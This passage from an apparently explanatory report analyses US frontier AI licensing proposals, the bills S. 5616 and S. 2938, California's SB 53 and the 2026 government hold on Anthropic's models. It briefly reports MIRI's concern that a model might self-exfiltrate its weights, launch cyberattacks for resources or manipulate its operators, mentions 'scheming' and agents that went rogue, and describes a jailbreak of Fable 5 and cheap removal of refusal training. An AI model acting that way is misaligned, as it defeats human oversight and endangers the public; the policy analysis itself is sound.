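The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law, and a license can count as property. This protection applies whether or not models are speech. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth*, a 1972 Supreme Court case about a professor whose university did not renew his one-year contract, a benefit counts as property only if a person has a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of getting it. A developer with a pending application may have little claim, but its claim is much stronger once it holds a license that the agency can revoke only on stated grounds.

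Mark and Scher suggest licenses that expire unless renewed on time, so that the government does not create an indefinite entitlement. Congress could also weaken a developer's claim to an entitlement by giving the agency wide discretion over who gets a license. But the *Bernstein* panel condemned that kind of discretion, so this approach would make the First Amendment problem worse.

In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia law that suspended an uninsured driver's license after an accident unless the driver posted security for possible damages, without considering whether the driver might have been at fault. The Court held that Georgia had to hold a hearing on that question before suspending the license. By analogy, a developer might demand a hearing on whether it broke a rule before losing its license. If the statute allows suspension for danger alone, however, fault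 is irrelevant, and the hearing should address whether the model is dangerous.

Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. In the test case, closing the service could cost the developer a great deal of money. The testers could be wrong, but other experts could try to reproduce their finding within days. If the finding is right, every day of delay gives someone a chance to get help with a biological weapon. The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to seize diseased food before any hearing. Mark and Scher think courts would probably let an agency suspend a model's license on the same basis, provided it has evidence of an impending emergency. Section 558(c) also excuses prior notice when public safety requires it.

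The developer would still be entitled to a hearing afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness racing trainer's license after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing but violated due process by not guaranteeing him a prompt one afterwards. A statute could therefore let an agency close the service on the day of the discovery, as long as it also set a date soon afterwards for the developer to challenge the test results. No court has decided how soon the hearing would have to be for an AI model, or whether the government would owe compensation to a developer that had followed every rule.

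## The Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework and the bill that followed in 2024

In April 2024 Republican senators Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine proposed requiring developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model. The license was unusually narrow, meant only to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and would probably have been easier to defend in court than a general one. In December the senators introduced a bill based on the plan, but it changed the license into a power to veto a release.

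### The framework of April 2024

The senators published their two-page framework on April 16 with a letter to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI. The letter appears in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), a release from Senator Angus King's office. In it, the senators asked Congress to consider a permanent framework and cited testimony from September 2023 that the government might lack the authority to deal with extreme risks from frontier models. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried more about a single tool that gathered it for people with no expertise.

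The framework used the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order and set duties at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases and vet their customers. A developer would notify an oversight body before it began training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft. Before releasing the model, the developer would have to have it evaluated and obtain a license.

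The evaluation would cover only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so an official could not refuse a company a license out of distrust. The Center for AI Policy's draft, published a week earlier, included a company's reputation in its scoring.

The licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, which would let the developer publish the weights, while a riskier model might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. The framework does not provide for moving a licensed model to a more restrictive tier, and it states no ground for suspending or revoking a license. As with the Blumenthal-Hawley outline, these omissions may mean little. A power to change tiers would let the agency respond to a danger discovered after licensing without closing a service completely. For instance, it could limit a hosted model to vetted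 customers so that hospitals and laboratories kept their access. It could not undo a mistaken open release, because published weights cannot be recalled.

The senators left open who would run the system and offered four candidates:

- A new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks.
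- The Commerce Department, which sets technical standards and controls exports.
- The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information.
- A new agency.

The Energy Department was probably best placed to check a reported weapons danger itself, because it already had the laboratories and staff with security clearances.

The senators called their letter "an attempt to start a dialogue", and Congress never voted on the framework. The AGORA archive, which hosts a copy of the framework, mistakenly lists it as enacted on April 16, 2024.

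### MIRI's objection that the framework left out loss of control

All four of the framework's risks involve people using a model to do harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems smarter than humans, asked the senators to add risks from a model's own behavior, or "model autonomy". Its comment of May 17 still called the framework "an excellent first step" (MIRI 2024). Even with a well-meaning and well-informed user, a model might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, copy its own weights to a less secure place, or manipulate the people operating it.

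If MIRI was right, a license for release would come too late for some dangers, because a model that acts on its own could do damage during training or while only the company's staff are using it. MIRI therefore wanted evaluations during development as well as before release. It admitted that these would be harder than tests for misuse, because testers would have to determine everything a model can do, not just what a person can get from it. Researchers could not yet reliably measure either.

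MIRI also objected to a fixed compute threshold. It estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would two years later take

10^26 ÷ 2^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25 operations,

an eighth of the threshold. MIRI wanted the regulator to have the authority to update the number quickly.

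Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can cheaply undo this training. For the open tier, MIRI recommended that regulators treat a model intended for open release as if it had no such training. Otherwise, an agency might license a model as low-risk because of refusals that would be removed within a week of its release. MIRI also asked for external audits, so that companies would not be "grading their own homework".

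### The reported Young-Cantwell bill and the Senate roadmap

A second licensing proposal appeared to be on its way that April. On April 18, IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for 'advanced' AI systems* (2024) relayed a Politico report that Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, planned a bill to license the deployment of advanced models.

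On the same day, Young and Cantwell introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with two other senators, as MeriTalk reported. It would have formally established the government's existing AI Safety Institute in law. The matching sponsors and date suggest this was the bill Politico had heard about. If so, either Politico misdescribed it or the senators dropped licensing before introducing it. They revived the act in February 2026. The institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would develop voluntary standards with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). There is no sign that the two senators ever introduced a licensing bill.

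Cantwell has since moved beyond voluntary standards. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan of October 7, 2026, under which independent auditors would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models. The plan includes loss of human control among the risks, as MIRI had wanted in 2024. MeriTalk does not mention a license, but a mandatory audit could work like one if failing it blocked the release.

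The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which received the four senators' letter, did not take up their licensing proposal either. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer led the group with Young and Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich. Its roadmap of May 15, 2024, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, does not recommend licensing AI models. The group had heard from supporters of licensing, since Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith both attended the first of its nine forums.

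The roadmap encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards. It asked Senate committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", leaving open the question the four senators had tried to answer. IAPP found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document. The group was much more specific about funding, endorsing at least $32 billion a year for nonmilitary AI innovation.

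One of the roadmap's national security recommendations could have led to something stricter than licensing. The group wanted a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should consider it classified, and suggested the Energy Department's treatment of nuclear secrets as a precedent. A developer could hardly sell public access to a classified system. But here too the group only asked committees to study the matter and proposed no rule.

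### How the license became a veto

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, run by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with a background in national security. The office would have $50 million in funding and staff on loan from eight named agencies. The bill combined two of the April candidates, the Commerce Department and an interagency body.

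The bill kept the 10^26 threshold and added radiological threats to the list of risks. Every two years the Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to the definition of a covered model, but only Congress could make them, which was nearly the opposite of what MIRI had asked for. The definition covers only a model that "is accessible to users in the United States", even though the bill concerns models that nobody outside the company can use yet. A court would probably read it to include models that the developer plans to make accessible, since the review would otherwise have no purpose.

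The senators dropped the notice before training. Developers would still have to follow federal standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity and report on how they did so, and owners of the largest data centers would have to report where those centers were. But a developer would not have to tell the office that it was about to train a particular model. The office would first hear about the model's release through this procedure:

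1. The developer tests the model with an evaluation that the office has designed. It sends the office the results and a written notice that it wants to deploy the model.
2. The under secretary may open a review, and has to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice.
3. The office compares the results with a standard rubric and may ask for more material. It then determines whether the developer has done enough to keep the model from producing dangerous outputs.
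4. If the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the five listed kinds to national security, the under secretary may prohibit its deployment. The office must notify the developer within five days of finishing the review and explain its decision.
5. The developer may request a rereview, which the office must finish within 90 days. It may also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

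The evaluation would measure how much a model raises a risk above a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create the threat without access to a covered frontier model. Information that anyone can find in a library therefore wouldn't count against a model. But the baseline would rise if models below the threshold became good at explaining pathogens, because a person could then do more without a frontier model. A new frontier model would then appear to add less danger.

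The April framework would have required a company to keep an unlicensed model in-house, but S. 5616 lets a developer that has tested its model and given notice release it without a response from the office. If the office does nothing, whether because it has too few staff or because it sees no problem, the release is lawful. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, calls this a "presumption of approval." The bill does not use that phrase, but its procedure has the same effect.

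The veto comes closer than most licensing proposals to meeting *Freedman*'s rule on the burden of proof, because the government would have to find that a model is dangerous. But the office could veto a model without first proving its case to a judge.

Under a veto, the government also has no permit, certificate or approval to suspend, because a developer that hears nothing from the office has not received one. Even a favorable review would probably not count as a license, because the developer could lawfully have released the model without it.

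The bill dropped the tiers along with the license. The under secretary could prohibit deployment, which the bill defines as providing any access outside the developer's custody, but had no stated power to limit a release to vetted customers. Unless the developer proposed a smaller release when it asked for a rereview, the office would have to either prohibit deployment of a model it had doubts about or allow its release to everyone. The company could still use a prohibited model internally, and MIRI thought some of the danger came from internal use.

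### No standstill and no second look

S. 5616 does not make developers wait after giving notice before they release a model. Under section 8, the developer must test the model and notify the office, and under section 9, no one may deploy a model that the under secretary has prohibited. A developer could therefore open its service to the public the day after giving notice, unless the under secretary had already prohibited it. By contrast, companies planning a large merger in the United States usually have to wait 30 days after notifying the government.

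The sponsors probably expected developers to wait, since they titled the procedure "Pre-Deployment review". But a court would hesitate to punish a company for ignoring a waiting period that the law did not contain. The best basis for a waiting period is section 8(e), which lets the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for the duties in that section. The Secretary might require notice at least 95 days before release, long enough to complete a full review and announce the result. A developer could respond that Congress would have written a three-month delay into the law if it had wanted one. The Secretary could also choose not to set a timeline.

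Releasing a model early would not necessarily defeat a review that was still open. A company that offered the model through an online service would probably have to close the service if the under secretary prohibited the model in the tenth week. But if the company had published the weights on the second day, the prohibition would come too late to have much effect. The lack of a standstill therefore does the most harm when developers publish weights, which is when the government most needs to act before release.

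The bill also has no clause for reopening a review. The under secretary can prohibit a model only after a review. The first review must follow the developer's notice and end within 90 days of the notice's acceptance. Another takes place only if the developer requests it after a prohibition, so new evidence of danger does not restart the process. The sponsors compared their evaluations to those of CFIUS, but S. 5616 omits that committee's limited power to reopen a deal it has cleared if a company gave it false information or intentionally broke the terms of an agreement with it.

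The office might get another chance with a new version of the model. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes (further trains) a covered model, so a retrained version may need its own evaluation and notice. The bill does not say how large a change must be to trigger these requirements. If a small change is enough, the bill could discourage safety fixes, as the Center for AI Policy's draft might have.

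### Penalties for breaking the rules

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The under secretary would have to impose a fine of up to $1 million a day for any breach of the act or its regulations. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court for "appropriate relief" over a breach, which could include an order to close a service.

As in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, a company would risk less by never notifying the office than by defying it. The prison term applies only after a prohibition, which requires a review, and a review starts with the developer's notice. A company that never gave notice therefore could not commit the crime. If it ran its service for 120 days before the government found out, it would owe at most $120 million, less than half of the roughly $280 million that the model in the test case might cost to train.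 A court order is a much better deterrent because a judge could close the service until the company tested its model and gave notice, and the office could then begin a review.

### The test case with dates

Suppose Congress had passed the bill in January 2025 and the office had its rules ready a year later. The office accepts the developer's notice on March 2, 2026, and opens a review. It must finish the review by May 30 and announce any prohibition by June 4. The developer's evaluation missed the biological danger, and the office relies mainly on those results, so it finds no problem. The developer waits for the result and opens its service on June 8.

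Testers discover the danger on October 8, eighteen weeks after the office's last chance to prohibit the model. The under secretary cannot reopen the review, and the Attorney General cannot sue because the developer has committed no violation, so the developer can lawfully keep the service running.

Releasing the model without waiting for the review would hardly change the outcome. If the developer had opened the service on March 3, the testers would have made their discovery on July 3, still 29 days too late. The office could use new evidence only during about the first three months. The office would also have more power over a dishonest developer than over this one, because a court could act against a company that skipped the evaluation or submitted false results.

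The bill works much better if the developer's own evaluation reveals the danger. The office would then prohibit the model on June 4. If the developer requested a rereview that day, it would have to end by September 1, and if the developer then appealed, the Secretary of Commerce would have until about the end of November to decide. Nine months is a long wait for a company, but the model would stay off the market throughout.

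The April framework has a different gap, because it has no clause for revoking the license the developer holds on October 8. If Congress had enacted it in that form, the developer could have cited *Seatrain* to challenge a revocation.

| Question | April framework | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs permission? | Releasing a frontier model | Nothing, though the government may forbid release |
| Who decides? | One of four candidate bodies | An under secretary in the Commerce Department |
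| Does the permission last after release? | Not stated | There is no permission |
| What triggers a stop? | Not stated | Insufficiently mitigated risk, found in a review |
| What must stop? | Not stated | All access outside the company |

The trigger in S. 5616 is better because it depends on danger, so a clean record would not protect a developer. But the power to act on that danger expires after 90 days. The framework has the better structure because the government could suspend a license, and a bill based on the framework would have needed only a short clause to say when. Adding the bill's trigger to the framework's license, without the 90-day limit, would have given the government the authority to close the service on October 8.

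The April framework is clearly stronger when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. The developer could not release the model without a license, and an agency that followed MIRI's advice would evaluate the model as if it never refused a request. Under S. 5616, the developer could post the weights the day after giving notice.

### Support for the bill and its expiry

The Center for AI Policy supported the bill, although it was much weaker than the center's own draft. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He was mostly right about innovation, since developers would not have to wait for an answer. The gain in security is less certain, because developers would run the tests themselves and the office could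 decide not to review the results. Still, if a developer's honest test showed that its model could help with a biological weapon, the bill would have given the government a legal way to stop the release, which federal law did not clearly provide in 2024.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also supported the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, called it the first comprehensive legislation on the existential risks of AI. That description does not account for MIRI's complaint. The bill expressly barred the office from requiring evaluations for any risk beyond the five it listed. The cyber category might have covered a model that broke into other computers on its own, but not one that manipulated its operators.

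Both groups knew that the senators had introduced the bill too late to pass. Green-Lowe called it a blueprint for 2025, and Carson wanted it to be a launchpad for the next Congress. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell then chaired, and expired fifteen days later when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Romney retired from the Senate the same day, and there is no sign that the other sponsors reintroduced it. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were again discussing a power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

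## The turn away from licensing in 2025

President Trump returned to office seventeen days after S. 5616 expired and rescinded Executive Order 14110. In May, Sam Altman, the best-known supporter of licensing in 2023, told senators that government approval of AI models would be "disastrous". In Congress, the main exception to this shift that year was a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, but it left licensing to a later recommendation.

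### The repeal of Executive Order 14110

Trump explained the repeal mainly in a second order, signed on January 23 and titled Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence. It described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation, called for AI systems free of ideological bias, and made it national policy to sustain American dominance in AI. A White House fact sheet said Biden's order had placed unnecessarily burdensome requirements on companies. Trump's order required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

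The repeal ended the requirement to report large training runs, which a licensing agency would have needed to know about. It did not abolish any license, but an administration that considered reporting too burdensome was unlikely to support licensing.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the new chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected that the order had laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and "regulatory certifications".

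The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, but it still proposed that the government lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models.

### Altman's testimony of May 2025

Altman testified before Cruz's committee on May 8, 2025, alongside Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to Lima-Strong's transcript (2025).

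GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* points out that a new licensing agency was Sam Altman's "number one" recommendation in May 2023.

Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman may have meant to reject only a heavy-handed process. But a license to release a model is a form of prior approval, and he did not suggest a lighter version he could accept. He also did not repeat his earlier distinction between existing and future models.

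Altman explained his change of mind when Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether companies could regulate themselves. He said they could not, and that some policy was good, but "as I've learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. People want products that are generally safe, he said, and airline passengers do not expect to test the plane themselves. That example better supports licensing, since passengers can trust a plane partly because the government certified it before the airline could fly it. Altman had also made the comparison with air travel in 2023, when he was defending licenses.

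Smith also changed his position. In September 2023 he had called licensing indispensable for the most advanced models, but in 2025 he agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements", which he said would really slow innovation.

Critics saw this as a response to politics and business. Tech Brew (2025) noted that a different party was in power. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, called it an about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025). In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his company and trying to "fit in with the vibes". He also asked whether OpenAI planned to stop vetting its own models, since Altman had called required vetting a disaster. The question is a little unfair, because a company can test its models without wanting to wait for an official's approval.

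People suspected Altman in 2023 of wanting licenses to keep out competitors, and in 2025 of opposing them to avoid the burden, so self-interest does not settle whether licensing is a good idea. He changed direction again in July 2026, shortly after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. He said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). That September he said he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after his first testimony, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

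### Competition with China

The argument about China depended on the American lead being small. Altman said the best American models were ahead, but by "not a huge amount of time". Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri guessed that Chinese language models were two to six months behind.

A licensing review can use up a lead of that size. If reviews took three months, as S. 5616 would have allowed, American companies that were six months ahead in development would be only three months ahead in products on the market, and companies that were two months ahead would fall a month behind. Smith thought the country whose technology was most widely adopted by the rest of the world would win the race. He told the senators that 78 percent of people live outside the United States and China, and that Huawei's success with 5G networks shows how hard it is to displace whoever arrives first.

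One answer is that a license for release would not stop a developer from training its next model during the review. If every review took three months, American products would always arrive three months late, but they would not fall further behind each year. Altman's partial reply was that companies improve their products by watching people use them for hard tasks, so a late release also delays what the company learns. Nobody at the hearing estimated the size of that effect.

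The argument is also weaker inside the United States, where a licensing law could cover Chinese companies too. But it would be hard to stop people from downloading a Chinese model's weights, and American companies selling abroad would still have to wait for licenses while their Chinese competitors did not.

Schatz replied that the country had to know what it was racing for, and that the aim was for American values to prevail. Mowshowitz thought the senators were exaggerating how competitive China was and using the race to dismiss every other concern. Senator Todd Young of Indiana argued that if the United States adopted no standards, other countries would write their own without consulting it. Smith agreed that this had already happened with privacy, where most sizable American companies follow European law even at home. "You must do something," he said. But Young was asking for standards,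 which a country can adopt without requiring licenses.

### Slow approvals and missing standards

Altman cited Europe as an example of delay, telling Schmitt that OpenAI had an inside joke about launching great new features that were "not available in the EU" because of the long process before a model could be released there. But the EU did not require a government license for general-purpose models, and the AI Act's main duties for them had not yet taken effect. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming blamed European privacy law for the delay. The example shows that legal risk can delay a release even when no official has to approve it, and a license would add to that delay.

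Smith said Microsoft's data centers usually got state and local permits in six to nine months, while the federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. An AI agency short of experts could cause similar delays.

A deadline for reviews would limit the delay, and the agency could also review a model while the company ran its own checks. Smith described a joint safety board through which Microsoft and OpenAI already decided whether a model was safe to release, so some of the agency's review might take place while the companies were waiting anyway. But a deadline would do little about a shortage of experts. An agency that ran out of time would have to either approve models it did not understand or refuse them for that reason.

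The lack of an agreed safety standard is a harder problem. Altman was nervous about the government setting standards too early, and wanted the industry to work them out before a public body might adopt them. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the witnesses needed the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to support standards. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

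If nobody can say how safe a model has to be, an agency cannot fairly refuse a license, and a developer cannot know what to fix. But if companies write the standard themselves, they can choose one that their own models pass. Hawley and Blumenthal's approach was roughly to have the government test models for a few years and use the results to write a standard, so that the first developers would not have to meet one before it existed.

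The objections about China and delay apply mainly to approval before release. A law that let companies release models freely, but let an agency suspend one on evidence of danger, would not delay any launch. It would still need a standard for what counts as dangerous, and it would worry investors. Intrator complained at the hearing that later rules might keep a company from fully using expensive infrastructure it had already built, and a sudden suspension could have the same effect.

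### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework called for a licensing regime. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced on September 29, 2025, would instead require the Energy Department to set up an evaluation program within 90 days of enactment and to advise Congress on permanent rules.

The bill covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Anyone who starts a training run for such a system is covered. The Energy Secretary can propose a different threshold, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it.

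Covered developers have two duties. They must participate in the program, and they must give the department whatever materials it requests to run it, which may include:

- the system's code and training data
- its model weights
- detailed information about its training and architecture

Under section 4(b), no one may deploy a covered system without complying with those duties. Deployment includes selling access and releasing an open model. A violation costs at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

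The program would test for more than the weapons and cyber risks in S. 5616. Its list of adverse incidents includes loss of human control, "scheming" (in which a system deceives its operators) and serious damage to civil liberties or the labor market. Testers would have to try to break a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks the testers found, and the department would recommend containment measures.

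The department would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, and would update it at least once a year. If the program took its full 90 days to open, the first plan would draw on at most nine months of testing. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", propose ways to monitor computing hardware, and say whether the government needs a new agency. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

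### Whether compliance is a license

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for government testing before release. That is probably the aim, but the text does not clearly require it. The program would "offer" testing, and the bill does not specify what a developer must do to "participate". If developers must finish the tests, the department could delay a release for as long as it kept testing, because the bill sets no deadline. A developer that only had to enroll and answer requests could release its model before the tests began.

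Under either reading, the department issues no permit that it could later suspend, and a developer does not have to pass any test. The developer must cooperate to release a model lawfully. This requirement probably continues for a hosted service, since the company provides access every day. If the company later refused to hand over its weights, it could no longer lawfully run the service, but a danger in the model would not make the service unlawful.

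Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but that the penalty makes it a "de facto regulatory scheme." That phrase is accurate with respect to information but too strong if regulation means controlling which models people can use.

In the test case, the developer has participated, given the department everything it asked for and launched its service. When testers find the biological danger four months later, the department can demand more information, run its own tests and recommend a fix. The developer can answer every request, ignore the recommendation and lawfully keep selling access. The department can then only describe the danger in its next report to Congress.

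Under S. 2938, finding a danger before release would not change the outcome much, because a developer could still release its model after the department told the developer in a report that the model helps with biological weapons. S. 5616 would have let the government prohibit that release. S. 2938 is better than S. 5616 at finding dangers, because federal testers could examine the weights themselves instead of relying mainly on the developer's results.

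The developer would have to comply before publishing the weights, but once it had complied, the bill would give the government no way to keep them private.

The Senate referred the bill to Cruz's Commerce Committee. The bill provided no new money for the program, and AGORA's copy, collected in February 2026, still listed it as a proposal.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, in July 2025. Dean Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House science office.

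Their main evidence against model thresholds was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained it to work through a problem before answering, and it performs better when it uses more computing power to do this. A threshold based on training compute does not count that extra computing, which happens after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

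Counting training compute is also getting harder. Legislators would have to decide whether to include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or used in a failed run that the company restarted. Basing the license requirement on dangerous capabilities instead, as Altman had preferred in 2023, would give developers a reason not to look for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. The developer in the test case might fall below the Center for AI Policy's $1 billion threshold for training costs but exceed this one, which also counts staff and experiments. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would still not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities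 spread to companies behind the frontier.

Regulating the company would also address risks that a license for a model might miss, such as poor protection against spies or the theft of an important algorithm. It would avoid arguments over when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could report dangerous new capabilities at regular intervals, whichever version had them.

The paper describes a range of rules that could apply to covered companies, from disclosure to nuclear-style oversight with operating licenses and continuous inspections. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not endorse a license and take no position on most of that range, though they call some meaningful transparency requirements "prudent and warranted". If Congress chose to license companies, it would still need a way to suspend one model without closing the whole company.

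### Disclosure in California's SB 53

California chose to require disclosure. On September 29, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, written by the state senator whose SB 1047 he had vetoed a year earlier. The law requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on severity.

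In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators, but they later removed it. Under the final law, according to CSIS, developers only have to disclose whether they used any. The law also omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. In the test case, California could check whether the developer had followed its published framework, but the state would have no release permit to withdraw.

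## Government holds on model releases in mid-2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration held back two companies' AI models within two weeks, although Congress had passed no AI licensing law. It stopped Anthropic's models with an export control order, and OpenAI delayed its own model at officials' request. The administration had earlier repealed President Biden's reporting rules as too burdensome. California's SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill had both left release decisions to developers.

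### Mythos and the June executive order

Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos on April 7, 2026. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company chose to give it only to a small group of firms, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organizations, for roughly 120 in total, and that the White House told the company it disagreed. The White House did not order Anthropic to drop the plan.

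President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after weeks of infighting over how restrictive its testing program should be and whether to make it mandatory. The final program was voluntary. The order's published text gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the classified cyber test and the framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get a model first.

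The order's disclaimer about licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those laws to impose a license requirement.

### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a more limited group. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a government license before any "foreign persons" could use either model, even inside the United States, and gave it less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. The requirement covered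 Anthropic's foreign employees. Since the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials described, only verbally, a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company had seen the technique find a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that Amazon researchers found the jailbreak and also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's tests indicated that less capable models could reproduce those results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

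The government's side came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his claim that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Those claims are hard to check without the government's evidence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

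### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of export. It had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The department can send them without public notice. Kessler said they also don't require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications usually involve.

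Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The two authorities the letter cited were a poor fit. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one was a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country. The other was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

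Under one export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. But a person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not its weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that export rules do not cover. Commerce's strongest counterargument is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. However, object code is exempt from this rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if they already covered it.

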